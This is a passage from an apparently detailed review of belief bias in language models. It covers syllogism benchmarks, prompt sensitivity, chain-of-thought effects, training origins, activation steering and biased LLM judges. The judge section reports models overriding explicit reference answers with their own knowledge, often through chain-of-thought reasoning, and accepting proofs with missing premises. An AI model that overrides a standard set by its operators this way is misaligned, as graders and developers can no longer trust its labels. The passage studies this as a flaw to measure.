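The two GPT-5-nano rows are the most informative because they differ only in the amount of reasoning. With little reasoning, the model rejected almost a third of the valid arguments in BIS Reasoning, compared with about one in a hundred at the default amount. Qwen3-32B did well even with its thinking mode off, but the prompt allowed models to explain their answers, so it may have done some reasoning in its reply.

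A high score on BIS Reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks because every argument is valid, so a model that always answered "yes" would get 100%. A low score is also ambiguous. Claude 3 Opus accepted only 7% of the arguments, but it may have let belief override logic or it may have judged whether the arguments were sound. Nguyen and colleagues interpret below-chance scores as a tendency to favour believable conclusions even when they are invalid, but their data set contains no invalid arguments and no believable conclusions. It would need both to separate belief bias from a general reluctance to say "yes".

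Prompt wording also made a large difference. The researchers re-asked GPT-4o 100 problems it had got wrong, using several prompts. With the original prompt it got only 5 right, so the errors were not random slips. It got 87 right when asked for step-by-step analysis, and 76 when warned of a possible conflict with belief and told to use strict logic. When asked casually whether the conclusion "matched" the premises, it got 3 right.

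A version of the original question that only added politeness recovered 65. Politeness gives no help with the logic, so GPT-4o must have been able to solve many of these problems already. The differences between prompts were smaller when the researchers wrote the instructions in English and kept the syllogisms in Japanese. Testing with a single prompt can therefore give a very inaccurate picture of what a model can do, though it may still be a fair guide to what the model will do when a user or developer phrases the question that way.

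Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, compared 14 models on valid and invalid arguments. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each by swapping the premises, replacing the nouns with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and doing both. They measured belief bias as accuracy on items where belief and logic agree minus accuracy on items where they conflict. This difference was positive for 12 of the 14 models and averaged 10.8 points.

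The best models had almost no gap, at 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.9 for GLM-4.6. DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi-K2 had gaps of 7.9 and 7.5 points. The largest gaps were 28 points for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Size was clearly not decisive, since GPT-OSS-20B had a far smaller gap than Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking and Llama 3.3 70B, which are several times larger.

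Those large gaps probably overstate the bias, because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 58 of the 78 conflict items are valid arguments, while 64 of the 82 other items are invalid. A model that answered "incorrect" to everything would get 26% of the conflict items and 78% of the others right, so it would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points without using any beliefs.

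Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments and about 2% of invalid ones. A model that accepted arguments at those rates regardless of what they were about would have a gap of 43 points, most of the 47 that Poddar and colleagues measured. For Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, the same calculation gives 30 points, slightly more than the measured gap. For Llama 3.3 70B, it gives 23, which leaves about 9 points that could be due to belief.

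Gemma 3 27B had a gap of −13.7 points, meaning it was more accurate on conflict items. Belief may still have hurt its accuracy, because it accepted 93% of valid arguments and more than half of the invalid ones, and that tendency to accept arguments would by itself produce a gap of about −25 points. The results for the best models are more reliable because those models were at least 97% accurate on conflict items, which leaves little room for a tendency to accept or reject too many arguments.

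The study also claims that the top models are poor at natural language understanding, because their answers matched the believability of the conclusions only about 52% of the time. But the prompt asked only about validity, and a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51% on this measure, since validity and believability agree on 82 of the 160 problems.

### Does written reasoning remove the bias?

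In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, a chain of thought reduced the content effect in nine of the ten models, and the tenth, Qwen3-32B, already had the lowest score. Scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without a chain of thought and from −0.006 to 0.147 with one. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano in BIS Reasoning also suggest that a chain of thought reduces the effect. Two other studies seem to contradict this.

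Poddar and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step made no overall difference to accuracy. Of 6,720 answers, 374 changed from wrong to right and 389 from right to wrong. But the same prompt told the model to respond with exactly one word, so it could not write down any steps. Models that reason privately before replying could have done so with or without the instruction. The result is therefore poor evidence about the effect of written reasoning.

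The other study, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026), scores a model by multiplying its accuracy by one minus its belief bias, so a perfect, unbiased model would get 100. A chain of thought raised this score from 50.8 to 81.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.8 to 69.9 for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 30.2 to 34.3 for Mistral-7B.

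For Qwen2.5-7B, the two research groups' results are closer than their conclusions suggest, because one group emphasises how much the bias fell and the other how much remains. Applying the same penalty to Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures gives about 44 for direct answers and 76 with a chain of thought. The results differ for Qwen3-14B, which scores about 97 by this calculation and 83 in Maraia and colleagues' table. One possible reason is that Maraia and colleagues told models to finish within a few sentences and cut them off at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked the Qwen3 models to think concisely, but their prompt set no such limit.

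Small models sometimes ignore instructions to reason. Bertolazzi and colleagues tried three versions of their chain-of-thought prompt, and on two of them Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered straight away. Its average content effect across the three was 0.226, compared with 0.147 for the version on which it did reason. Researchers who don't check whether a model reasoned could mistake its failure to do so for evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

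Even a model that does reason can reach the wrong answer because of belief. Maraia and colleagues give the example of an argument with the premises "all cows are mammals" and "some mammals are not birds" and the conclusion "no birds are cows." The argument is invalid because the conclusion would be false if every bird were a cow, yet both premises could still be true, with dogs as mammals that are not birds. The model called the argument valid on the grounds that a bird can't be a cow because a bird is not a mammal.

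That reason is true, and together with the first premise it would prove the conclusion, but it isn't one of the premises. The model added this fact to the argument and then approved the altered version, although the prompt told it to ignore plausibility. Maraia and colleagues report that this kind of failure appears consistently on conflict items. Because the reasoning looks careful, a reader who also believes the conclusion could easily miss the addition.

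Together, these findings suggest that written reasoning helps a model much more when the model uses it to work through the premises than when it uses it to defend an answer that already seems right. The larger and newer models in these studies work through the premises more reliably, but written reasoning does not always help, and the older 7-billion-parameter models gained the least or the least consistently from it.

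### Are simple syllogisms now too easy?

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 99.2% of Poddar and colleagues' conflict items and all of the others. Scores this high show that a model can handle syllogisms, but they can hardly detect any bias that would appear on harder problems. Harder problems are worth testing because Trippas and colleagues found that belief affected people's accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. Models still seem to have some difficulty with syllogisms, since GPT-5-mini got 8% of the conflict items in NeuBAROCO wrong. Without matching items on which belief and logic agree, however, we can't tell how many of those errors were due to belief.

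In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) made deductions harder by adding comparisons to a chain. For example, a chain of two comparisons is that Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen, from which it follows that Leo is taller than Owen.

Ninety-nine people first read eight jumbled statements that together ranked nine animals by weight. Going only by those statements, they had to say which of two animals weighed more. About half of them got true statements. The rest got a shuffled ranking that often contradicted what they knew. The second group was less accurate, especially when the right answer was false in the real world. Its accuracy also fell when the two animals were further apart in the ranking, because people had to connect more statements to reach the answer. In the first group accuracy rose with distance,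 presumably because people could answer from what they knew of the animals, and large differences in weight are easy to recall.

The researchers then gave language models similar problems about real-world rankings, such as US states by population. The prompts gave the true order, the reverse order or a shuffled one. When models answered directly, they were more accurate with the true order than with the reverse in 81 of 110 combinations of model and ranking. The stronger a model's knowledge of the true ranking, the worse it tended to do when the prompt reversed it. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on the reversed problems in 98 of 110 combinations.

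The amount of reasoning needed also grew with the length of the chain. For Qwen3-32B on state populations, the number of tokens needed to get within 90% of its best accuracy increased with distance when the order was reversed or shuffled. This suggests that a reasoning allowance large enough to overcome belief on a two-premise syllogism could be too small for a longer argument. The task doesn't quite test validity, because the model chooses between two items rather than assessing someone else's argument. The effect was also common but not universal, since the true order gave no advantage in 29 of the 110 combinations.

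*DERELAB* (2026) tests defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. It measures whether models fail to update when new evidence goes against their expectations. This failure is closer to confirmation bias than to belief bias, since the model has to revise a conclusion and not just assess one, but in both biases prior belief interferes with using the information given. The effect was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. For most models, it was larger when a general rule had exceptions than when items inherited properties from a category. Extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B, which matches the results on syllogisms.

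Models trained to reason at length can also err in the opposite direction. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind NeuBAROCO, tested four reasoning models on inferences where formal logic and ordinary judgement disagree. In classical logic, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", because a conditional with a false first part counts as true. Few people would accept that inference, but the models accepted nearly all inferences of this kind.

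Instructions moved the models towards formal logic more easily than away from it. Even when the prompt asked for plausibility, relevance and common sense, two of the four reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, gave the formal-logic answer about as often as the everyday one. Ozeki and colleagues varied the form of the inference, not the believability of its conclusion, so this is not direct evidence on belief bias. But it helps explain the near-perfect syllogism scores. If a model tends to treat any question about what follows as an exercise in formal logic, it will do best on questions that look like logic exercises, and might do worse on an argument in ordinary prose with no request to check its validity.

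A search found no belief-bias tests of the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest recent work is *The Illusion of What If* (2026), a benchmark in which models write open-ended answers about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.1, and both did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These scores show that leading models still found it hard to reason from a false premise in mid-2026, but the cause is unclear, because a long answer can lose marks for incomplete coverage or a missed consequence as well as for reverting to real-world facts.

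Testing a strong model for belief bias might require measuring something other than accuracy. In Lampinen and colleagues' puddles-and-seas task, content had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the models were less confident when the right answer contradicted common belief. For models that reason at length, the amount of reasoning could also reveal bias. Russin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and found that they needed almost no reasoning steps when the premises matched what they had learned. When the premises reversed it, the number of steps grew with the length of the chain of premises. If a strong model likewise needs extra reasoning to accept an unbelievable conclusion, it could look unbiased until someone reduces its reasoning allowance. GPT-5-nano's score on BIS Reasoning fell by almost 30 points when researchers did this, and a developer might do the same to save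 money on a judge that labels thousands of answers.

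## Where does the bias in language models come from?

Language models show belief bias, as people do, and may have learned it by copying faulty arguments in human writing. They could also have learned it without copying anyone's mistakes, because in most writing the conclusions that follow from an argument are also true. Removing faulty arguments from the training text would help only if models learned the bias from those arguments.

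### Copying or convergence?

Lampinen and colleagues describe two possible sources of the bias. Models may copy faulty inferences that people wrote down, much as people pick up habits of reasoning from each other. Or people and models may both come to rely on prior beliefs because doing so is useful. It helps people draw accurate conclusions in familiar situations and helps models predict text, most of which is believable.

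Suppose a model's training text contains 100 arguments, each correctly labeled as valid or invalid. Eighty are valid, and 76 of those have true conclusions. Twenty are invalid, and only five of those have true conclusions. A reader who ignored the logic and called an argument valid if its conclusion was true and invalid if it was false would be right 91 times out of 100. A model could learn that rule from this text without seeing anyone mistake an invalid argument for a valid one.

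Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in real training data have true premises, leaving too few valid arguments with false premises for models to learn that validity and truth are different. They did not check this against any training data.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models from scratch on artificial text. They would independently vary whether the text shows people accepting invalid arguments for believable conclusions, and whether its valid arguments usually have true conclusions or have true and false ones equally often. If models copy human mistakes, the bias should appear whenever the text contains those mistakes. If models converge on the bias, it should appear whenever validity and truth usually go together, even if every inference in the text is correct. Both explanations could be right.

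The existing evidence is less direct. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, studied InferSent, an early network trained on 550,000 pairs of sentences to classify whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair to fit a requested label. InferSent classified 85% of the standard test pairs correctly, but it did not reliably apply simple rules, such as the rule that "the woman is more cheerful than the man" implies "the man is less cheerful than the woman". It relied on cruder heuristics that worked because the workers' sentences contained unintended regularities. With extra training data, it learned some abstract rules and applied them in new contexts, but it still made errors that the researchers liken to belief bias. So a network can learn a shortcut of this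 general kind from regularities in its data, though InferSent was far simpler than a modern language model.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports a similar result for large models. The researchers started with pairs of statements in which the first implied the second, then replaced the first with a random premise so that the second no longer followed. Models were still more likely to label the second statement as following if their own answers indicated that it had appeared in their training data. People seldom write that an unrelated premise proves a familiar fact, so this error is hard to explain as copying from human text.

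If models copied their biases from people, they should also make the same specific mistakes, but they do so only in part. Lampinen and colleagues found that the syllogisms people got wrong tended to be harder for models too, but that models and people made different mistakes on the card problem. Convergence could also explain the similarities, since some arguments may be harder for any reasoner. On this evidence, convergence seems more likely to be the main cause. Nobody has ruled out copying, but researchers haven't shown that models inherited these biases from people.

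### Does instruction tuning create the bias?

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. It then learns to imitate good answers, which is called instruction tuning, and often to satisfy preference labels. Finding out when the bias appears shows developers where to intervene, but it doesn't settle how the bias arises, because either explanation could apply at any stage.

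Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through later training. They gave the models syllogisms about real things and about nonsense ones, such as "all zint are thade". For valid arguments, the score is accuracy when the conclusion is believable minus accuracy when the argument is about nonsense. For invalid arguments, it is accuracy when the conclusion is unbelievable minus accuracy when the argument is about nonsense. A positive score means belief helped the model get the right answer.

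| Model | Later training | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.26 | 0.31 |

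The pretrained models had bias scores close to zero, and the tuned models scored much higher. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies the bias, but they left open whether the bias originates in pretraining.

However, a model that gives the same answer to every question also scores zero, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. On another task in the study, DaVinci nearly always picked the last option. Among the three GPT models, the more accurate ones had higher bias scores, as one would expect if the pretrained model was hardly responding to the arguments.

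The score also depends heavily on the nonsense problems, so a model that does badly on them can get a high score even if believability has no effect on its answers about real things. The score excludes conflict items.

Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in models that had only been pretrained, and instruction tuning did not consistently change them. So instruction tuning can't be the only source of the bias, though it may make an existing tendency easier to see.

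### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, a swap they called cross-tuning. The first dataset was Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, which OLMo's developers had used to finetune their model. The second was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks and had been used to turn T5 into Flan-T5. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which gave twelve models. To reduce computation, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

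They then scored each model on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring and loss aversion, on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores meant a bias in the human direction. If pretraining determines the biases, models built on the same pretrained model should have similar sets of scores. If instruction data determines them, models trained on the same instruction data should have similar scores instead.

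The main measure was the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models resemble their own group more than the other group. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Only the pretraining score was statistically significant. When the researchers compared models on thousands of individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, and both were significant. Pretraining mattered more in both comparisons, but scores this low mean the groups overlapped a lot.

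Six models that other developers built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data. This is weak confirmation, because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the best grouping would come up by chance one time in ten.

Belief bias was one of the 32, but the results for the cross-tuned models include only the score for valid arguments. The averages over three seeds were:

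| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the instruction data moved the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while changing the pretrained model moved it by about 0.3. This separation is much clearer than the one in the silhouette scores. The researchers chose these two models partly because their original tuned versions had opposite signs on this measure, and the signs stayed the same when the instruction data was swapped.

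But OLMo's negative score is the reverse of belief bias, since the model did better on valid arguments about nonsense than on valid arguments with believable conclusions. The fully tuned OLMo that its developers released scored −0.32 on valid arguments and 0.53 on invalid ones, which means it rejected arguments about real things more often than arguments about nonsense, whether or not they were valid. The model may have a general tendency to answer "invalid" when an argument is about real things, in which case believability has little to do with the result.

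The size of the bias depended on the tuning method as well as the data. The released Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on valid arguments, but T5 scored only 0.10 when Itzhak and colleagues retrained it on a smaller version of Flan with a method that needed fewer computing resources. That difference is larger than any they got by swapping the data. Before tuning, both pretrained models had scored close to zero on this measure. The researchers hypothesize that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning then brings out. For belief bias, the experiment supports the narrower claim that something in pretraining affects how a tuned model responds to believable arguments.

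Cross-tuning also doesn't measure the effect of preference training, which comes later. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked bias in Olmo-3-7B through its public training stages. The total proportion of bias was 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after DPO on preference data, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. These totals are not specific to belief bias, but they are a reason not to assume that only pretraining matters.

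### Validity and plausibility inside a model

The bias must appear somewhere in a model's internal workings, whatever its origin. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for it in the ten open models whose content effects they had measured.

At each of its layers, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, known as an activation. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model gave its verdict on a syllogism. For each layer, they averaged the activations for all the syllogisms the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

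validity direction = average(called valid) − average(called invalid)

They then asked the same model whether single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", were true in the real world, and made a second subtraction:

plausibility direction = average(called true) − average(called false)

They sorted the items by the model's own answers, including its mistakes, to find out what the model treated as valid or true.

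To test whether the directions affected a model's answers, the researchers changed its activations while it was working, a technique known as steering. They added the validity direction when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". In late layers, this reversed nearly every verdict. Steering with the plausibility direction did the same for judgements of truth. Neither direction had much effect in early layers.

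The researchers then compared the validity and plausibility directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. They also extracted directions for two control tasks, distinguishing harmful from harmless requests and broader from narrower terms. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. The second control used the same vocabulary as the syllogisms, so shared words can't explain the overlap between validity and plausibility. The controls don't rule out a more general direction for agreement, though, since "valid" and "true" are both ways of endorsing something and "broader term" is not.

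Models with more similar directions also tended to have larger content effects, on the score that averages the effect of believability over valid and invalid arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt:

content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 if the model answers directly

At a similarity of 0.55, this predicts a content effect of 0.23 for direct answers and 0.05 for answers with a chain of thought. The link between similarity and the content effect was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval for the coefficient: 0.10 to 1.01).

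To test whether the overlap causes the bias or only correlates with it across models, the researchers also steered the models' judgements. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction changed verdicts on validity, and doing the same with the validity direction changed verdicts on truth. In nine of the ten models, steering reversed more than 75% of verdicts in at least one layer. The tenth, Qwen3-4B, reached about 50%. This is good evidence that a model's representation of plausibility can alter its verdict on an argument. But it is not wholly independent of the similarity result, because when two directions overlap, adding one also adds part of the other.

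*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used another method and also found interference between logic and knowledge. It identified a small set of components that models use for syllogisms written in symbols. These components suppress the term that both premises share and carry the remaining information to the conclusion. They were necessary and sufficient for symbolic syllogisms. The models had learned a procedure that didn't depend on content, but knowledge from pretraining still interfered with it when the same syllogisms were about real things.

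### Pulling the two apart

If overlap causes the bias, reducing the overlap should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over the whole validity task, subtracted the average over the whole plausibility task, and multiplied the result by 1.5. Adding this vector should push the model towards treating a problem as a question about logic rather than facts. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the vector cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072.

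Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 81.62% to 82.21%. Because the study's accuracy figures are plain averages over the four kinds of syllogism, we can work out that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% on conflict items and fell from 99% to about 86% on the others. The vector made the model's errors much less dependent on belief but only slightly less frequent. This could still improve a judge that supplies training labels, because errors that don't all favour believable conclusions are less likely to teach the next model to favour such conclusions.

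In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper also reports that steering raised accuracy from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the second figure is doubtful. It is identical to the accuracy listed for the same model with a chain of thought and no steering, and it is exactly the average of the four chain-of-thought accuracies listed there. It may have ended up in the steering results by mistake.

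A chain of thought also reduces the content effect, but it doesn't seem to do so by separating the two directions. Their similarity was about the same with or without it (p = 0.625), and steering with the wrong direction still worked. In Qwen2.5-32B, however, a chain of thought made the activations for each verdict group more tightly and lie further from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". Working through the premises may make the model's verdict more decisive, so that belief is less likely to reverse it. The influence of belief would remain, which would help explain why the bias can return when a model has less room to reason.

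This evidence doesn't show whether the bias comes from copying or convergence. Overlapping directions could form in a model that copied people's errors or in one that learned from correct arguments with mostly true conclusions.

### Inside a biased judge

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied models solving logic problems. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to models grading answers from 1 to 10. They tested seven judges on seven kinds of irrelevant cue, including length, emotional tone, citations and claims about who wrote the answer. One cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. On Llama-3.1-8B, such notes lowered the score by an average of 1.56 points, the largest effect of any cue. Cues that made an answer look bad generally moved scores much more than cues that made it look good.

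In three open models, the researchers compared activations for the same answer with and without a cue, using cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. The differences were concentrated in a few directions for each kind of bias. Adding one of these directions while the judge read an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue returned the score nearly to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. A direction taken from one bias had some effect on another, but less than half as much as that bias's own direction.

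These directions could also help predict when a judge would go wrong. Xu and colleagues tested a simple predictor on three sets of questions they had not used to find the directions. Its AUC for telling fair scores from scores that a cue had lowered was 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for a language model that only read the text.

The seven biases in the study did not include belief bias, because every cue had to leave an answer's facts and logic unchanged, and making a conclusion more or less believable changes what the answer claims. The study therefore shows that some judge biases have an internal signature that researchers can find and alter, but it does not show that belief bias has one in a judge. To look for one, researchers would need to record a judge's activations while it scores pairs of answers whose arguments share a logical form but differ in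 how believable their conclusions are.

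## Does belief also sway a model that is judging another's answer?

Most of what researchers know about belief bias in language models comes from short logic problems, in which a model reads some premises and says whether a conclusion follows. A judge that supplies preference labels instead reads a full answer with the reasons for it, and often has to choose between two answers. Its instructions rarely say to treat the premises as true or to consider only validity.

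These differences could make the bias weaker or stronger. Written reasons give a judge something to check, and a second answer might expose a flaw in the first. But fluent reasons can hide a gap, and a judge picking the "better" answer may count a believable conclusion as a merit. Sometimes it should, because a user who asks whether walking is good for the heart may be better off with a true answer backed by a weak argument than a false answer backed by a valid one. So a model that scores well on syllogisms may not judge arguments well.

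### What would a direct test look like?

A direct test would show a judge two answers that draw different conclusions from the same premises, one validly and one invalidly. For example, a prompt based on the penguin syllogisms could ask what follows if no birds can fly and some penguins can fly. Answer A concludes that some penguins are not birds, which is valid but unbelievable. Answer B concludes that some birds are not penguins, which is believable but invalid. Each answer includes a few sentences of explanation, and the judge has to choose the one with the better reasoning.

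A matching prompt would swap the birds and the penguins, so that the valid conclusion is also the believable one. The logic is the same in both prompts, so if the judge picks the valid answer more often in one, the difference must come from the content.

A judge with the same d' and criteria as the imaginary reasoner described earlier would pick the valid answer about 95% of the time when that answer's conclusion was the believable one, and about 42% of the time when it wasn't. A developer who tested only the first case would overestimate the judge's accuracy.

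A search of research papers found no study that gives AI judges this test, or any other that compares a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion with an invalid argument for a believable one, though it may have missed one. The evidence below is indirect and comes from studies of what judges do when their knowledge conflicts with their instructions, or when a bad answer comes with good-looking reasons.

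In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a judge model compared arguments by other models and rated those that contradicted the debaters' prior beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This is not clear evidence against belief bias in the judge, because the judge didn't necessarily share the debaters' beliefs and the arguments may have differed in quality.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

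Developers often give a judge a reference answer and ask only whether a candidate answer agrees with it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what a judge does when the reference contradicts the judge's own knowledge. The researchers took questions from four data sets, including SciQ, which covers science, and PopQA, which is largely "who" questions. For each question they prepared a false reference to replace the original, and wrote two candidate answers, one matching each reference.

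One item is about what Iceland is made up of. The original reference answer is "volcanoes" and the swapped one is "glaciers". With the swapped reference, a judge that follows its instructions should mark "glaciers" correct and "volcanoes" incorrect.

The researchers made the false references in two main ways. For random swaps, they took an answer of the same type from another question, so the reference was often absurd, such as 126 for the number of University of California campuses. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a wrong but sensible answer.

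Thirteen models acted as judges. On SciQ, GPT-4o was 98.5% accurate with the original references and 49.8% accurate with random swaps. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less, but GPT-4o's still fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family.

This task contains a small deduction. If the right answer is whatever the reference says, and the candidate says the same thing, then the candidate is right. With a swapped reference, a judge that marks "glaciers" correct accepts a valid inference to an unbelievable conclusion. A judge that marks "volcanoes" correct accepts a believable conclusion that doesn't follow. Both are therefore a kind of conflict item, and the judges failed on them in different ways. These are the results for SciQ with random swaps:

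| Judge | Accepted false answers that matched the reference (ideal: 100%) | Accepted true answers that did not match it (ideal: 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |

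A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would accept all of the true answers and none of the false ones. Qwen2.5-72B tended toward this pattern, and its acceptance rates resemble those of the 1983 students on conflict items.

GPT-4o instead rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer, as if a correct answer had to both match the reference and be true. Its accuracy was 49.8% because it rejected most of the answers it should have accepted as well as most of those it should have rejected, not because it was guessing.

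To check whether swapping itself was the problem, the researchers found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the judges were about as accurate with the swapped references as with the originals, so judges can follow a swapped reference they agree with.

However, this also means they coped about equally well with the original references, which contradicted their own answers to these questions. Disagreement alone doesn't seem to make a judge ignore a reference. The judges may have held weaker beliefs about questions they got wrong. Some of their answers were also close in meaning to the original references. For example, when the question asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

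Other comparisons suggest that the strength of a belief matters. On FreshQA, which sorts questions by how quickly their answers change, judges lost more accuracy on permanent facts than on fast-changing ones. They also lost more when the false reference named a famous person (for example, Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man) than when it named an obscure one.

On SciQ with random swaps, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B was 49.3% accurate and the thinking version about 85%. For Qwen3-4B, the thinking version accepted far more of the matching answers but also far more of the true answers that didn't match, so accuracy rose only from 54.7% to 58.3%. The thinking and ordinary versions were trained separately, so thinking before answering may not explain the whole difference.

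The researchers also tried to fix the problem by changing GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they swapped the references.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
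| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Chain of thought with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

A direct instruction helped in every case, but most of the loss remained. Worked examples made little difference or did harm. A chain of thought helped with plausible swaps and on PopQA, but it made GPT-4o much worse with random swaps on SciQ. Accuracy there fell by 66 points, to at most 34%, which is well below chance. Voting didn't fix this because the errors all went in the same direction.

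Lee and colleagues read 50 random-swap cases in which a chain of thought had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one. In every case, the judge had used its own knowledge to override the reference. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference and the candidate answer were both Bing Russell. The judge reasoned that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate incorrect. This resembles the syllogism studies, where written reasoning helped little when a model used it to defend an answer that already seemed right.

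The random swaps may overstate the problem, because a developer might want a judge to object to an absurd reference. This objection applies less to the plausible swaps, and GPT-4o still lost 22 points with them on SciQ. The study is good evidence that a judge's knowledge can override an explicit standard. But these judges only had to match an answer to a reference, and the answers contained no argument to assess.

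### Supplying a missing premise

A judge that does assess an argument may inadvertently repair it. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove conclusions from lists of facts and rules, citing the premises used at each step. They then compared two ways of checking the proofs. In one, a language model judged them directly. In the other, a language model only translated each step into formal logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 tested whether the step followed from its cited premises.

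In one problem, Rule 5 (shortened here) makes "controlled" true if "operational" and "dispensers" are both true. The model QwQ-32B wrote a proof that inferred "controlled" from "operational" and "dispensers" without citing the rule. The prover rejected this step because nothing cited in it connects the two facts to the conclusion, but the language model judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues call this a gap-filling bias and argue that judges put plausibility ahead of logical entailment.

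The example shows that judges can be lenient about incomplete proofs, but not that a believable conclusion made them so. The conclusion about "controlled" followed from the full list of premises, which included Rule 5, but the proof didn't cite every premise it needed. A judge could have filled that gap by reading the list, without relying on any belief about the world. In the similar-looking error about cows and birds, a model called the syllogism valid after adding a true fact from outside the problem, that a bird is not a mammal.

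It is also a single example, and the study gives no separate rate for gap-filling. The closest figures show how often each checker agreed with the human annotators, four graduate students who were also authors of the study.

| Checker | Agreement on single steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
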